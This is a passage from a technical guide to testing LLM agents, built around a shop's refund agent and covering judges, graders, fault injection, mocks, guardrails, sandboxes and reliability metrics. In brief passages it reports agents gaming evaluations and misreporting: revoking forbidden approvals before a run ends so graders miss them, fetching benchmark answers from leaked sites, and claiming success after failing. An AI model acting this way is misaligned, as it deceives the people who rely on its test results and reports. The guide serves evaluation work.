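The judge and the people agreed on 86 of the 100 runs. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. People passed 44% of the runs and the judge passed 34%, so *p*ₑ = 0.44 × 0.34 + 0.56 × 0.66 ≈ 0.52, and κ ≈ 0.71. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

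Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare. Ma and colleagues used another judge to check whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly. It agreed with a human on 77 of 100 runs, but it would have agreed on 90 if it had passed every run. It caught 4 of the 10 runs in which the user had failed, and κ was only 0.14.

It also matters which kind of error a judge makes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrongly passed 2 of the 56 failed runs (3.6%) and wrongly failed 12 of the 44 good ones (27%). Another model, Qwen 3.5, agreed with people slightly more often overall, but it wrongly passed 18% of the failed runs. Ma and colleagues preferred the stricter judge, and the shop should too if a wrong pass could let a bad refund through. It might choose the other judge for grading tone. With only 56 failed runs, Claude's true rate of wrong passes could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence.

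Engineers who adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees with their labels may have fitted it only to those examples. To prevent this in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), two annotators labelled 30 items for developing the judge and another 30 only after its instructions were final. The researchers accepted a judge if it reached a κ of at least 0.70 on both sets and people rejected no more than 15% of its findings that an agent had lied. The shop can later use the same kind of labels to correct the failure rates it gets from a judge in production.

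### Grading the path or the outcome

The kettle task is graded on the final state and some of the steps that led to it. Anthropic found that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls was too brittle, and thinks it is often better to grade what the agent produced.

Akshathala and colleagues argue for looking at the steps as well. They built their agents on GPT-4o, gave them a searchable memory and simulated company data, and ran three scenarios three times each. In one scenario, the agent had to secure a storage bucket that had exposed sensitive data to the public for five days. It completed the task in all three runs, and its ratio of tools used to tools required was 0.97. But it scored 33% for diagnosing before acting and made 67% of the mandatory tool calls with the right parameters. It never looked up dependencies before it acted, and it retrieved 13.1% of the memories the researchers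 had marked as necessary.

Nine runs of an older model on synthetic data cannot show how common this is. The researchers also concede that their list of expected behaviour may omit valid solutions, so the memory score is hard to interpret. The agent secured the bucket without most of the listed memories and may not have needed them all. The missing dependency check is more serious because changing the bucket's access rules could have cut off a service that was entitled to use it.

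Their other scenarios show further problems with grading. An agent told to cut server costs scored 0% for completion because it stopped to ask permission before shutting servers down, even though the scenario's company policy required approval. In a third scenario, about a slow payment service, the judge model gave 100% for completion, safety and memory. The logs showed a completion rate of 33% and an average of two failures to respect the environment's limits, such as changing a protected production server, so the judge needed calibration before anyone used its scores.

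A test can require a step without prescribing the whole sequence. After looking up the order, the refund agent has to search the policy, verify the customer and request the refund, which it can do in six sequences. A test that compares the run with one recorded sequence accepts only one of them. The shop's rule is that every refund request must come after a successful identity check on the same account. A test of this rule accepts three of the six.

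In one of those three, the agent pays before it reads the policy. The shop could forbid that too, or it could allow either sequence and rely on the task with the 40-day-old order. An agent that pays without reading the policy will probably fail that task even if only the outcome is graded.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) applies this approach to agents that help patients obtain care. It has 47 simulated cases built from real ones, each with a required set of outcomes that can include alternatives. Whenever the agent acts, code checks whether it has the necessary permission and evidence and whether the case prohibits the action, but the agent can otherwise choose its own route. Fourteen models made 1,974 runs and reached all the required outcomes in 921. In 254 of those (28%), the agent broke a rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached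 the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%.

How much an outcome grader misses depends on the work. Of 3,195 runs in *NFTBench* (2026), where agents trade digital collectibles, 63 (2%) passed when only the final state was graded but failed the full grader. In *BABA-Bench*, the share was 13%. Most of the 63 involved forbidden approvals, which let another party move the owner's assets. An agent can grant such an approval and revoke it before the run ends. When the researchers inserted 254 cases of this kind, a comparison of the first and last states missed 239.

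The count of violations also depends on what the tester treats as a rule. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses judge models to check traces against them. In one airline conversation that earned a perfect score on tau2-bench, the tool flagged a remark that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", because the policy banned subjective comments. It also marked the agent down for not checking the bookings again after cancelling them, a step that came from a plan the tool itself had predicted. Failing runs for such reasons would create the brittle tests that Anthropic warns about.

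Once the shop has settled which rules are mandatory, it must decide how breaking one affects the score. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), whose paper is also called *Beyond Task Completion*, don't count a completed task as a success if the agent broke a rule. Anthropic favours partial credit, because an agent that verifies the customer and then fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at once. The shop can combine the two by giving partial credit for progress but no credit to any run that includes a forbidden action.

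### When the test is at fault

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%, with no change to the model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's developers, attributes most of the rise to the harness. When Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, replaced the developers' harness with Claude Code, the score rose to 78%. Anthropic describes the new harness as less constrained, but the developers are unsure why it helped so much. The older Opus 4.1 had scored almost 10 points higher with their harness than with Claude Code.

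Corrections to the tests added the other 17 points. The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range calculated from the results. Where all three results were identical, the range was a single value, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Other tasks allowed more than one reasonable interpretation. The developers regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one because its dataset was no longer online. These faults had been hard to see when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%. A team that trusted the 42% score could have rejected a model that was able to do the work.

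Such faults are common even in prominent benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 coding tasks in the previous version. Some tests required behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions gave away the solution. Graders can also be too lenient. *Veritas* found weak graders in 57 of 146 tau2-bench tasks. In 33, the grader accepted a solution that was nearly right, and in the other 24, the database comparison passed an agent that did nothing.

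Reading failed runs mostly reveals graders that are too strict. To find graders that are too lenient, testers have to submit wrong solutions on purpose or look for ways to earn undeserved credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, checks its graders for both faults. In one of its examples, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a grader that checks only the waypoints would also accept a driving route.

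The shop's engineers can do the same before they add the kettle task to the suite. They give the graders four runs that must fail: one that does nothing, one that refunds $46, one that refunds the toaster and one that verifies the customer only after paying the refund. Both reference runs must pass. The run that does nothing matters most for tasks where the agent should refuse, because an agent that crashes at the start leaves the refunds table exactly as a correct refusal would. A grader for those tasks must also check the reply.

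### Capability suites, regression suites and tests written first

The shop should separate the tasks its agent already handles from those it still mostly fails. The tasks it handles form the regression suite, where the pass rate should stay near 100% and a drop means something has broken. The others form the capability suite, where a low score is normal and a rise shows progress. A combined score can hide a drop in the regression suite. Suppose a new version passes 36 of 40 regression tasks, down from 40, and 7 of 10 capability tasks, up from 2. The total rises from 42 to 43, even though the agent now fails four tasks it used to handle.

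When the agent reliably passes a capability task, the engineers move the task to the regression suite, which can later form part of a release gate. They need harder tasks to replace the ones they move. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's coding tests covered only single responses and did not capture the model's gains on longer work.

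Anthropic also recommends writing capability tasks before the agent can do them, a practice it calls eval-driven development. Suppose the shop wants its agent to handle refunds on gifts. Two engineers could read "support gift refunds" and build different things. To write the first task, the engineers must decide whether the money goes to the giver or the recipient, whose identity the agent should verify, and whether the giver should find out. The agent will score zero on the new tasks at first, but it would also score zero if the tasks were broken, so the reference solution is the only evidence that they work.

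This resembles test-driven development, in which programmers write a failing test and then the code that passes it. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, argue that this method does not suit agents because it relies on fixed requirements and pass/fail results and stops at release. The shop can still grade each trial pass/fail if it sets its target as a share of trials passed, over many trials. But fixed requirements are a limit, because customers will keep bringing cases that nobody planned for.

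Xia and colleagues propose a four-step cycle. A team first writes an evaluation plan from users' goals, legal requirements and the agent's design, giving priority to the most harmful failures. It then builds test cases from benchmarks, expert knowledge, earlier results and synthetic data. Next, it evaluates the agent before release and in live use, looking at intermediate steps as well as final results. Finally, it uses the findings to adjust the running agent or redesign it, and failures found in live use become new test cases.

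The proposal came from a review of 134 academic sources and 27 tools and other industry sources, mostly from a search in June 2024. Only 29% of the academic sources reported using evaluation results to improve the design, compared with 81% of the industry sources. The practice was therefore already common in industry, but these figures do not measure whether teams that follow it build better agents.

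## Testing the parts of an agent separately

If the refund agent fails the kettle task, the fault could lie in a tool, in the policy search, in the model's choice of action or in the code that connects them. A component-level test narrows the fault to one of these. A test that leaves out the model can also run in milliseconds. Researchers have given component-level testing less attention than testing the whole agent. *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on linking metrics to components, cites an analysis in which over 66% of studies relied almost entirely on overall accuracy or success rates.

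### Tools and their errors

Tools are the easiest parts to isolate because engineers can usually call them without a model. For the order lookup, the shop's engineers submit three inputs: order number 5521, a number that belongs to no order, and an empty string. They count how often the result matches the specification and check that each error message identifies the problem. If the lookup returns an empty record for an unknown number, the model has to infer what went wrong.

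The harder tests concern a database or payment provider that misbehaves. Engineers create these conditions by fault injection, in which a thin layer of code around the tool returns a chosen fault at a chosen moment. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents under stress, lists eight types of fault, including timeouts, rate limits, stale data and schema drift, where an outside service changes the format of its data. The shop could inject these five:

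| Injected fault | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| The order lookup times out once. | The harness retries, and the run continues. |
| The lookup returns order 5521 without a price. | The tool reports a missing price, and never a price of $0. |
| The database renames the field "price". | The tool reports an error, and no refund goes out. |
| The lookup returns an old copy of an order that the shop has since refunded. | The payment tool refuses a second refund. |
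| The payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives. | The refunds table contains one refund, and the harness finds it. |

The last fault can cost the shop money. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) defines a tool as atomic if its response always correctly reflects how the call changed the state of the world. A payment tool is not atomic, because the network can fail after the provider has paid. If the agent sees the timeout and tries again, it pays the customer twice.

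Their remedy is to check the state before retrying. The harness looks for the refund and may retry only if it confirms that the refund doesn't exist. It may not retry if the state is still unclear. Each request also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment system recognise and ignore repeated requests.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested safeguards of this kind by replaying 96 recorded model replies against a test system and interrupting it at set points. In 200 cases where a crash was followed by a replay, each of three simpler setups repeated the action 117 times, while the full set of safeguards never did. Another version kept the idempotency keys but did not check the target system after a crash. It also made no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, it could not establish whether the action had happened. For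 this fault, the shop therefore needs to assert both that one refund exists and that the harness has confirmed it. The safeguards also reduced throughput to about one-seventh that of the simplest setup.

A timeout produces an error message, but a wrong value may not. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. They did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault. Telling the models to check every result did not improve detection. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind today's best, so the rates may have changed.

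Retrying cannot fix a wrong value that arrives without an error. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) added retries to the weakest of its five agents. The agent's success on timeouts rose from as low as 30% to 100%, but with stale data it still succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten.

A tool should explicitly report any problem it can detect. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 biological databases and similar resources that agents reach through a shared toolkit. It confirmed 91 cases in which a call seemed to succeed but information was missing or misleading. Of these, 52 arose in the resources' own interfaces and 25 in the code that wraps those interfaces for the agent. The audit looked for cases where the documentation already suggested a weakness, so it does not give a failure rate. In one example, which could also occur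 in any shop's system, a tool returns the first page of results and the agent treats it as the complete list. To test for this, the shop's engineers can give a test customer 60 orders, set the lookup to return 50 at a time, and require the result to state that ten are missing.

### Scripted replies, traces and assertions

Much of the harness runs only after the model has produced an output, but a live model is slow, costs money and may not produce the reply the engineer wants to test. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) replace the live model with a mock, an object that accepts the same requests and returns replies the engineer wrote in advance. They call the approach structural testing because it examines the agent's internal workings as well as what the user sees.

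To test the kettle refund, the engineer scripts five model replies. The first four request the order lookup, the policy search, the identity check and a refund of $64, and the fifth tells the customer about the refund. The mock returns them one at a time, and the test supplies the customer's code after the third. The harness, tools and guardrail are the real ones. The harness parses each reply, runs the tools on a test database and applies the guardrail, recording the trace as it goes.

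When the run ends, assertions check the trace for conditions that must hold for the test to pass. This test has three: the payment tool ran exactly once, it received order 5521 and $64, and a successful identity check came first.

Since the scripted replies never vary, a failure has to come from the harness, the tools or the test itself. Engineers can also script replies that a good model would rarely produce, such as one that requests the refund without doing the identity check. If the payment goes through, no code enforces the shop's rule, and the shop is relying entirely on the model to follow instructions. With a live model, the engineers might need thousands of runs to see it skip the check once.

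### Code that acts on the model's output

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well developers test this part of the harness. It defines LLM-dependent harness code as the harness statements that depend, directly or indirectly, on a model's output. In symbols, LDH(*A*) = {*h* ∈ *H*(*A*) | ∃ *s* ∈ *S*: *s* → *h*}, where *H*(*A*) is the set of harness statements in agent *A*, *S* is the set of statements that call a model, and the arrow means that *h* depends on *s*. In the refund agent, this includes the code that parses a refund request and the guardrail that checks its amount, but not the code that loads the shop's settings at startup.

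Their first measure is coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Suppose the guardrail has three lines: a condition that checks whether the amount is above $100, a line that holds the refund for staff, and a line that pays it. A test with a $64 refund runs two of the three lines, so line coverage is 67%. It takes one of the two branches that follow the condition, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a second test with a $240 refund brings both to 100%.

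Tests can cover all the code and still miss a fault. To measure how well they detect faults, a program makes many slightly changed versions of the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. If a mutant changes "above $100" to "$100 or above", the guardrail still allows $64 and holds $240, so both tests pass and the mutant survives. A test with exactly $100.00 kills it, because only the mutant holds that amount.

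Xiong and colleagues applied these measures to the existing tests of ten popular open-source agents. The table gives the results for LLM-dependent harness code in three of them and the average for all ten.

| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| **Average of ten** | **44.3%** | **41.2%** | **33.6%** |

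On average, the tests missed about two-thirds of the inserted faults. This code made up 22% of the lines in the ten projects but 32% of the branches, so it contained a disproportionate share of the decisions. In eight of the ten agents, its line coverage was lower than the whole project's.

Xiong and colleagues attribute much of Kimi Code's lead to reusable test helpers. These helpers build fake model replies with all the fields a real reply would have, and imitate valid sequences of replies and tool results. OpenClaw's developers also use many mocks, but assemble them case by case, which makes it harder to reach code deep in the harness. This comparison comes from inspecting two projects, so other differences between them may also matter.

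They then built a test generator, HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for code that existing tests don't cover and looks up the data formats that each part expects. On recent versions of the agents, its tests exposed 122 real bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs when the paper appeared. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates websites. The agent removed passwords and similar secrets from its saved history but missed those inside nested lists.

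Generated tests still miss many bugs. In a separate trial on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, HarnessTester received the location of each bug and exposed 43, while the best general-purpose generators exposed two.

A mock can behave differently from the real component if its writer gets that component's behaviour wrong. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compared mocks written by six language models and three coding agents. The coding agents' mocks ran successfully more often, but they did not consistently match the real components more closely, and tests could pass despite the mismatch. The shop can reduce this risk by copying the format of its scripted replies from real ones.

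#### Bugs at the boundary between model and harness

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can help testers choose which model replies to script. It covers bugs that appear only when a particular model reply meets harness code that handles it badly. The researchers found 255 such bugs (8.4%) among 3,037 well-discussed issues from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI.

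The most common symptom, in 108 cases, was a silent error, where the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result. There were also 71 crashes, 34 cases where the user saw an error message instead of a reply, 33 retry loops and 9 hangs. The true share of silent errors may be higher, because a user has to notice one before reporting it.

The model had most often ignored an instruction (67 cases), supplied unexpected tool arguments (62) or replied in a format that the parser did not accept (49). The effect depended on the harness. Unexpected arguments caused a crash in 11 of 12 LangChain cases. In Gemini-CLI they caused a retry loop in 13 of 29, because the harness often returned the error to the model for another attempt. Sometimes the model's output was valid. In one Gemini-CLI case, it wrote a commit message, the note that accompanies a saved change to code, with some words in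 backticks. The command shell interpreted those words as a command and dropped them from the message.

For the refund agent, the engineers could script an amount of "sixty-four dollars", a request without an order number, a call to a tool that does not exist, and an empty reply. None of these should lead to a payment, and the harness should either give the model a usable error or stop the run. Chen and colleagues advise keeping any reply that triggers a new bug in live use and using it in a mock. Otherwise the developers have to wait for the model to produce that reply again before they can test a fix.

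#### Correct calls that change before they run

A harness can also alter a call that the model wrote correctly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, traced calls through as many as five steps between the model's output and the program that acts on it. Each step reads the text, may change it, and passes it on. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which looks up a variable named `test` instead of printing the word.

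To observe this without rerunning a command, they replaced the receiving program with one that only reported what it received. They then used the original program's parser to decide whether the difference changed the meaning.

The study's main data are 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows in 261 work sessions. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls at risk, meaning those with an embedded block of text, doubled backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. Where it merged doubled backslashes, the wrong command ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. All ten harnesses in the study changed at least one call on Windows or Linux. On Linux, however, commands arrived intact whenever the harness passed them directly to the shell as an argument, so the 12.0% does not apply to agents in general.

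These changes can make a harness fault look like a model error. In the Windows sessions, 426 calls failed with a Bash or Python syntax error, but 306 of them were valid when the model wrote them. In another test, 13 models had to write a commit message that contained quotation marks. All wrote a correct command, but only 1 of the 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 ended with the agent claiming success.

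The refund agent sends the order, amount and reason to its tools as separate values, so they don't pass through a shell. The values can still change along the way, as when one server that accepted separate values turned a backslash in a web address into a forward slash. To test for this, the engineers can replace the payment provider with a program that records what it receives. They can then script a refund whose reason contains quotation marks, an apostrophe and a line break, and compare every recorded field with the scripted request.

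### Search and memory

To test the policy search alone, the engineers collect customer questions and mark the passages needed to answer each one correctly. Precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the search returns. Suppose four passages are relevant to the cracked kettle question, and the search returns five passages, three of them relevant. Precision is 3/5, or 60%, and recall is 3/4, or 75%. If the search returned ten passages, including all four relevant ones, recall would rise to 100% and precision would fall to 40%.

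Low precision gives the model more irrelevant text to read. Low recall is usually more dangerous for the shop, because the missing passage may be the one that excludes clearance goods from refunds. The engineers should also look at individual misses, because a search with an average recall of 95% may still never find the passage on gifts.

Memory needs several tests of its own. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) divides memory into storage, extraction, retrieval and maintenance, and criticises existing benchmarks for relying mainly on end-to-end scores. For the refund agent, a storage test restarts the system halfway through the kettle conversation and checks that the records survive. An extraction test checks that those records include the order number and the pending identity check. A retrieval test checks that the harness supplies them when the customer returns, and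 supplies nothing about other customers. A maintenance test changes the email address on the account and checks that the agent no longer finds the old one.

Long conversations need a further test, because many harnesses condense them to fit the model's context limit. Chen and colleagues describe a Codex run in which the agent had edited several files before the harness condensed the conversation. The summary omitted the edits, so the agent made a new plan as if it had just started. A summary that omitted a completed refund could lead the shop's agent to issue another. The engineers can script a long conversation that includes a refund, force the harness to condense it, and check that the summary still mentions the refund.

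The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a model may not act on the right fact even when memory supplies it. To measure this, the shop has to test the model's decision.

### A single decision by the model

This test calls the real model and keeps everything around it fixed. The engineers save a conversation up to the moment of a decision, send it to the model, and grade only the next output, without running any tools. They repeat the test many times and accept any next step that the shop's rules permit.

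*PSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating tool use, separates planning, selecting a tool and supplying its arguments. The last two are easy to score from a frozen conversation. Suppose the shop freezes the kettle conversation just after the identity check, with both the $64 kettle and the $64 toaster on the account. In 200 trials, the model selects the refund tool 196 times and gives the right order and amount in 186 of those. Selection accuracy is 98%, argument accuracy is about 95% (186/196), and both are right in 93% of trials. If most of the wrong arguments are for the toaster, the engineers might first change how the lookup tool presents the two orders.

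Kohl and colleagues script some of an agent's replies and leave others live, so that the test reaches the decision they want to check. In one example, the test of an agent that helps drivers with their cars scripts the greeting and a scan of the vehicle, then switches to the live model when the driver asks for winter tyres. Assertions check that the agent looked up appointments and booked one for the right reason. Kohl and colleagues also suggest sending the same request in different languages, since the correct tool call stays the same even if the wording of the reply changes. The shop could test complaints in German this way without a German-speaking grader.

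Frozen conversations become outdated. If the shop rewrites its instructions or tool descriptions, the engineers have to rebuild the saved text with the current harness, or they will be testing an old version of the agent. A new model might also never have reached that point in the conversation by itself.

### Guardrails

A missed block occurs when a guardrail lets through a request that it should stop, and a false block when it stops a legitimate one. Engineers need to test with both kinds of request, because a guardrail that blocks everything would pass a test containing only requests it should stop.

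The tests should cover a negative amount, an amount in euros, and two refunds of $60 on the same order, as well as amounts close to the $100 limit. A guardrail that checks each request separately will allow both $60 refunds, although they total $120. Before anyone can write the expected result for that test, the shop has to decide whether its rule permits both refunds.

A guardrail that uses a model needs a larger test sample. Suppose the shop adds one that screens messages for fraud. In a test on 100 fraudulent and 900 legitimate messages, it stops 90 of the fraudulent ones and 18 of the legitimate ones, so it misses 10% of the fraud and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate messages. If 1 in 500 live messages is fraudulent, 100,000 messages will include 200 fraudulent ones. At the same rates, the guardrail will stop 180 of those and 1,996 legitimate messages, so about 92% of the messages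 it stops will be legitimate. The shop will need either enough staff to review the stopped messages or a more precise guardrail.

A test of a guardrail can also replace too much of the agent. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) built tests from six recorded incidents, including one where the agent based a refund on the order number, which could mean refunding $5,521 for order 5521. The fix was a cap on refunds. If a test replaces both the model and the refund tool with their recorded outputs, it returns the same bad refund whether or not the cap exists. Their method replays the model's recorded request but runs the tool live, with its new code.

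They compared the two methods on 192 mutants of the corrected tools. The tests that replaced everything killed none, and the tests with a live tool killed 51. None of the surviving mutants allowed the recorded unsafe action. No test using the available recordings could have killed 110 of the survivors. Some of these changed "above" to "at or above" in a limit that the recorded amount far exceeded, so the shop still needs its test at exactly $100.00. The six incidents were small, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests themselves, so the result supports the method but does not show how many faults it would catch in a real agent.

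Xiong and colleagues found that, in harness code that depends on an LLM, developers tested policy checks better than other kinds of decision. Tests covered every possible result of 15 of the 30 policy checks sampled. The researchers suggest this is because a test can easily replace the policy with a fixed yes or no. Such a test shows that the harness acts on the answer, but developers still have to test whether the answer is right.

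### Many cheap tests and a few expensive ones

Kohl and colleagues arrange their tests in a pyramid, a long-standing idea in software engineering. The bottom layer has many quick tests of single parts. The middle layer tests how parts work together, often with scripted model replies, and the top layer has a few tests of the whole agent. Each layer runs only if the one below it passes, so a broken order lookup stops the testing before the shop pays for any full conversations.

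Their evidence for the benefits is qualitative. Developers who used the methods on systems including the driver assistant and an agent that investigates faults in cloud services reported faster diagnosis and tests that were easier to reuse. Kohl and colleagues acknowledge that a large study comparing development with and without structural tests would be stronger evidence. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that many projects rely mainly on ordinary regression tests, the conventional part of such a pyramid, and test agents' multi-step behaviour much less systematically.

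The lower layers cannot replace the top one. A scripted reply covers only behaviour that an engineer thought of or recorded. If a model update makes the agent write amounts in words, every test with a scripted "$64" will still pass. Scripted tests also can't estimate how often the model will make a mistake, because the engineer decides when the scripted mistakes happen.

Parts that pass their tests separately can also fail when they work together. *PSE* points out that a component's accuracy does not directly capture its effects on the rest of a run. A later section covers how component scores combine. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists eight kinds of failure between agents and tools. It notes that retries are riskier with a model because the second request may differ from the first.

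Suppose the payment system builds its idempotency key from the order number and the amount. In the tool's test, two identical requests for $64 correctly produce one refund. In a full run, the first refund succeeds but the confirmation is lost, so the model tries again, this time adding the $6 postage and requesting $70. The payment system treats this as a new request because the amount is different, and the customer receives $134 in refunds for a $64 kettle.

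## Testing the whole agent in a simulated environment

To catch the $134 refund before release, the shop has to run the whole agent, with its real model, harness, tools and guardrail, on a complete request. This requires a sandbox where no real money can move, someone to play the customer, and a way to check what changed by the end of the run.

### Building the sandbox

The engineers can run most of the shop's own code against a test database and replace only the parts that reach the outside world, such as the payment provider and the email service. Anthropic advises that the agent under test should work roughly as it does in production, so it should also use the production instructions and tool descriptions.

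The test data should be as messy as the real data. If every test customer has a single order, the agent can never refund the wrong one. The database needs customers who have ordered two similar kettles, as well as merged accounts, partly cancelled orders and refunds that a colleague has already issued.

Each trial then starts from a fresh copy, but restoring the database alone may not be enough. If the payment test system still holds the idempotency key from the first trial, it will ignore the refund in the second, and a correct run will fail. The agent's memory may also contain a note from an earlier trial that order 5521 qualifies for a refund. The reset must also remove the git history that helped Claude in Anthropic's internal tests, because it can contain an earlier attempt's solution. The safest method is to build the whole environment from a stored image for each trial and delete it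 afterwards.

Trials can also affect each other through the machine they share. If the machine runs out of memory and ten trials fail, the report will show ten failures with one cause, and calculations that treat the trials as independent will be wrong.

The correct answer must stay outside the sandbox. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of test results, describes three leaks its researchers found in their setup for GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require browsing the web and working with files. The agent could open a folder that contained the correct answer, and some file paths included the benchmark's name, from which a model could infer that it was being tested. In many cases the agent also went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers cleaned the files and paths and blocked common sites that host the benchmark.

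When a task involves a conversation, a second model plays the customer. In the kettle task, its instructions describe the cracked kettle, the refund the customer wants and the customer's manner, and include a rule to give the order number only when asked. The model also needs access to the test inbox, where the identity code arrives. Its instructions should leave out the correct outcome. If they included the correct refund of $64, the simulated customer might correct an agent that offered $46, and the test would miss the error.

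When the conversation ends, the sandbox finishes any queued work, such as a refund waiting for the payment system, and a program compares the database with the expected final state. In tau-bench, the agent passes only if the database matches and its replies contain the information the customer needed, which the program checks by matching text.

### One success or success every time

Two measures summarise repeated trials of a task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

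pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (pass@3), but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). With ten trials, pass@k is almost 100% and pass^k is below 6%.

pass@k suits products where one good result is enough and someone can recognise it. A programmer might ask a coding agent for three versions of a fix, run the project's tests on each, and keep the one that passes. The refund agent gets no such choice, since each customer sees one attempt and a wrong payment has already gone out. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents like this, whose users expect reliable behaviour every time.

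Both measures have to be calculated from the success rate on each task, because the average across tasks doesn't show how the failures are distributed. The two agents below have the same average success rate.

| | Average success | At least one of three succeeds | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| **Agent B** always passes three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

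Agent B may be easier to fix. Agent A could fail any customer, but if all of Agent B's failures concern merged accounts, the shop can send those customers to a person until engineers repair the fault.

To estimate pass^k, testers usually run more than *k* trials. If *c* of *n* trials succeed, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded. With five successes in six trials and *k* = 4, all four trials succeeded in 5 of the 15 possible groups, or 33%. Raising the observed success rate, 5/6, to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

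*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this estimate on 18 recent models. The benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the test required 16 correct answers per family, four for each variant, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra dropped from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 91.2% to 63.0%.

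In these results, GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few questions, so it answered all 16 correctly much more often than the roughly 70% of the time (0.978^16) expected if its errors had fallen at random. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six attempts, and half from questions where its answers varied.

Small changes to a question also mattered. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failing variant. A shop that tests the kettle complaint in a single wording could therefore miss a failure on a close variant. It should also test a complaint about a toaster, a different order of events and a customer who mentions the damage last.

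The study covers single answers without tools, so it measures models rather than agents. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so failures are more common in the study than in everyday use. The results still show that even the strongest models of late 2026 are inconsistent on some simple questions.

### Measuring four kinds of reliability

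An agent can be unreliable in ways that repeated trials of one task don't reveal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Its four dimensions are consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong.

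The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA's 165 validation tasks and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, leaving out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected tool faults.

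The table lists their twelve metrics and the lowest and highest scores in Princeton's results. The metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
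| | Order of actions | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
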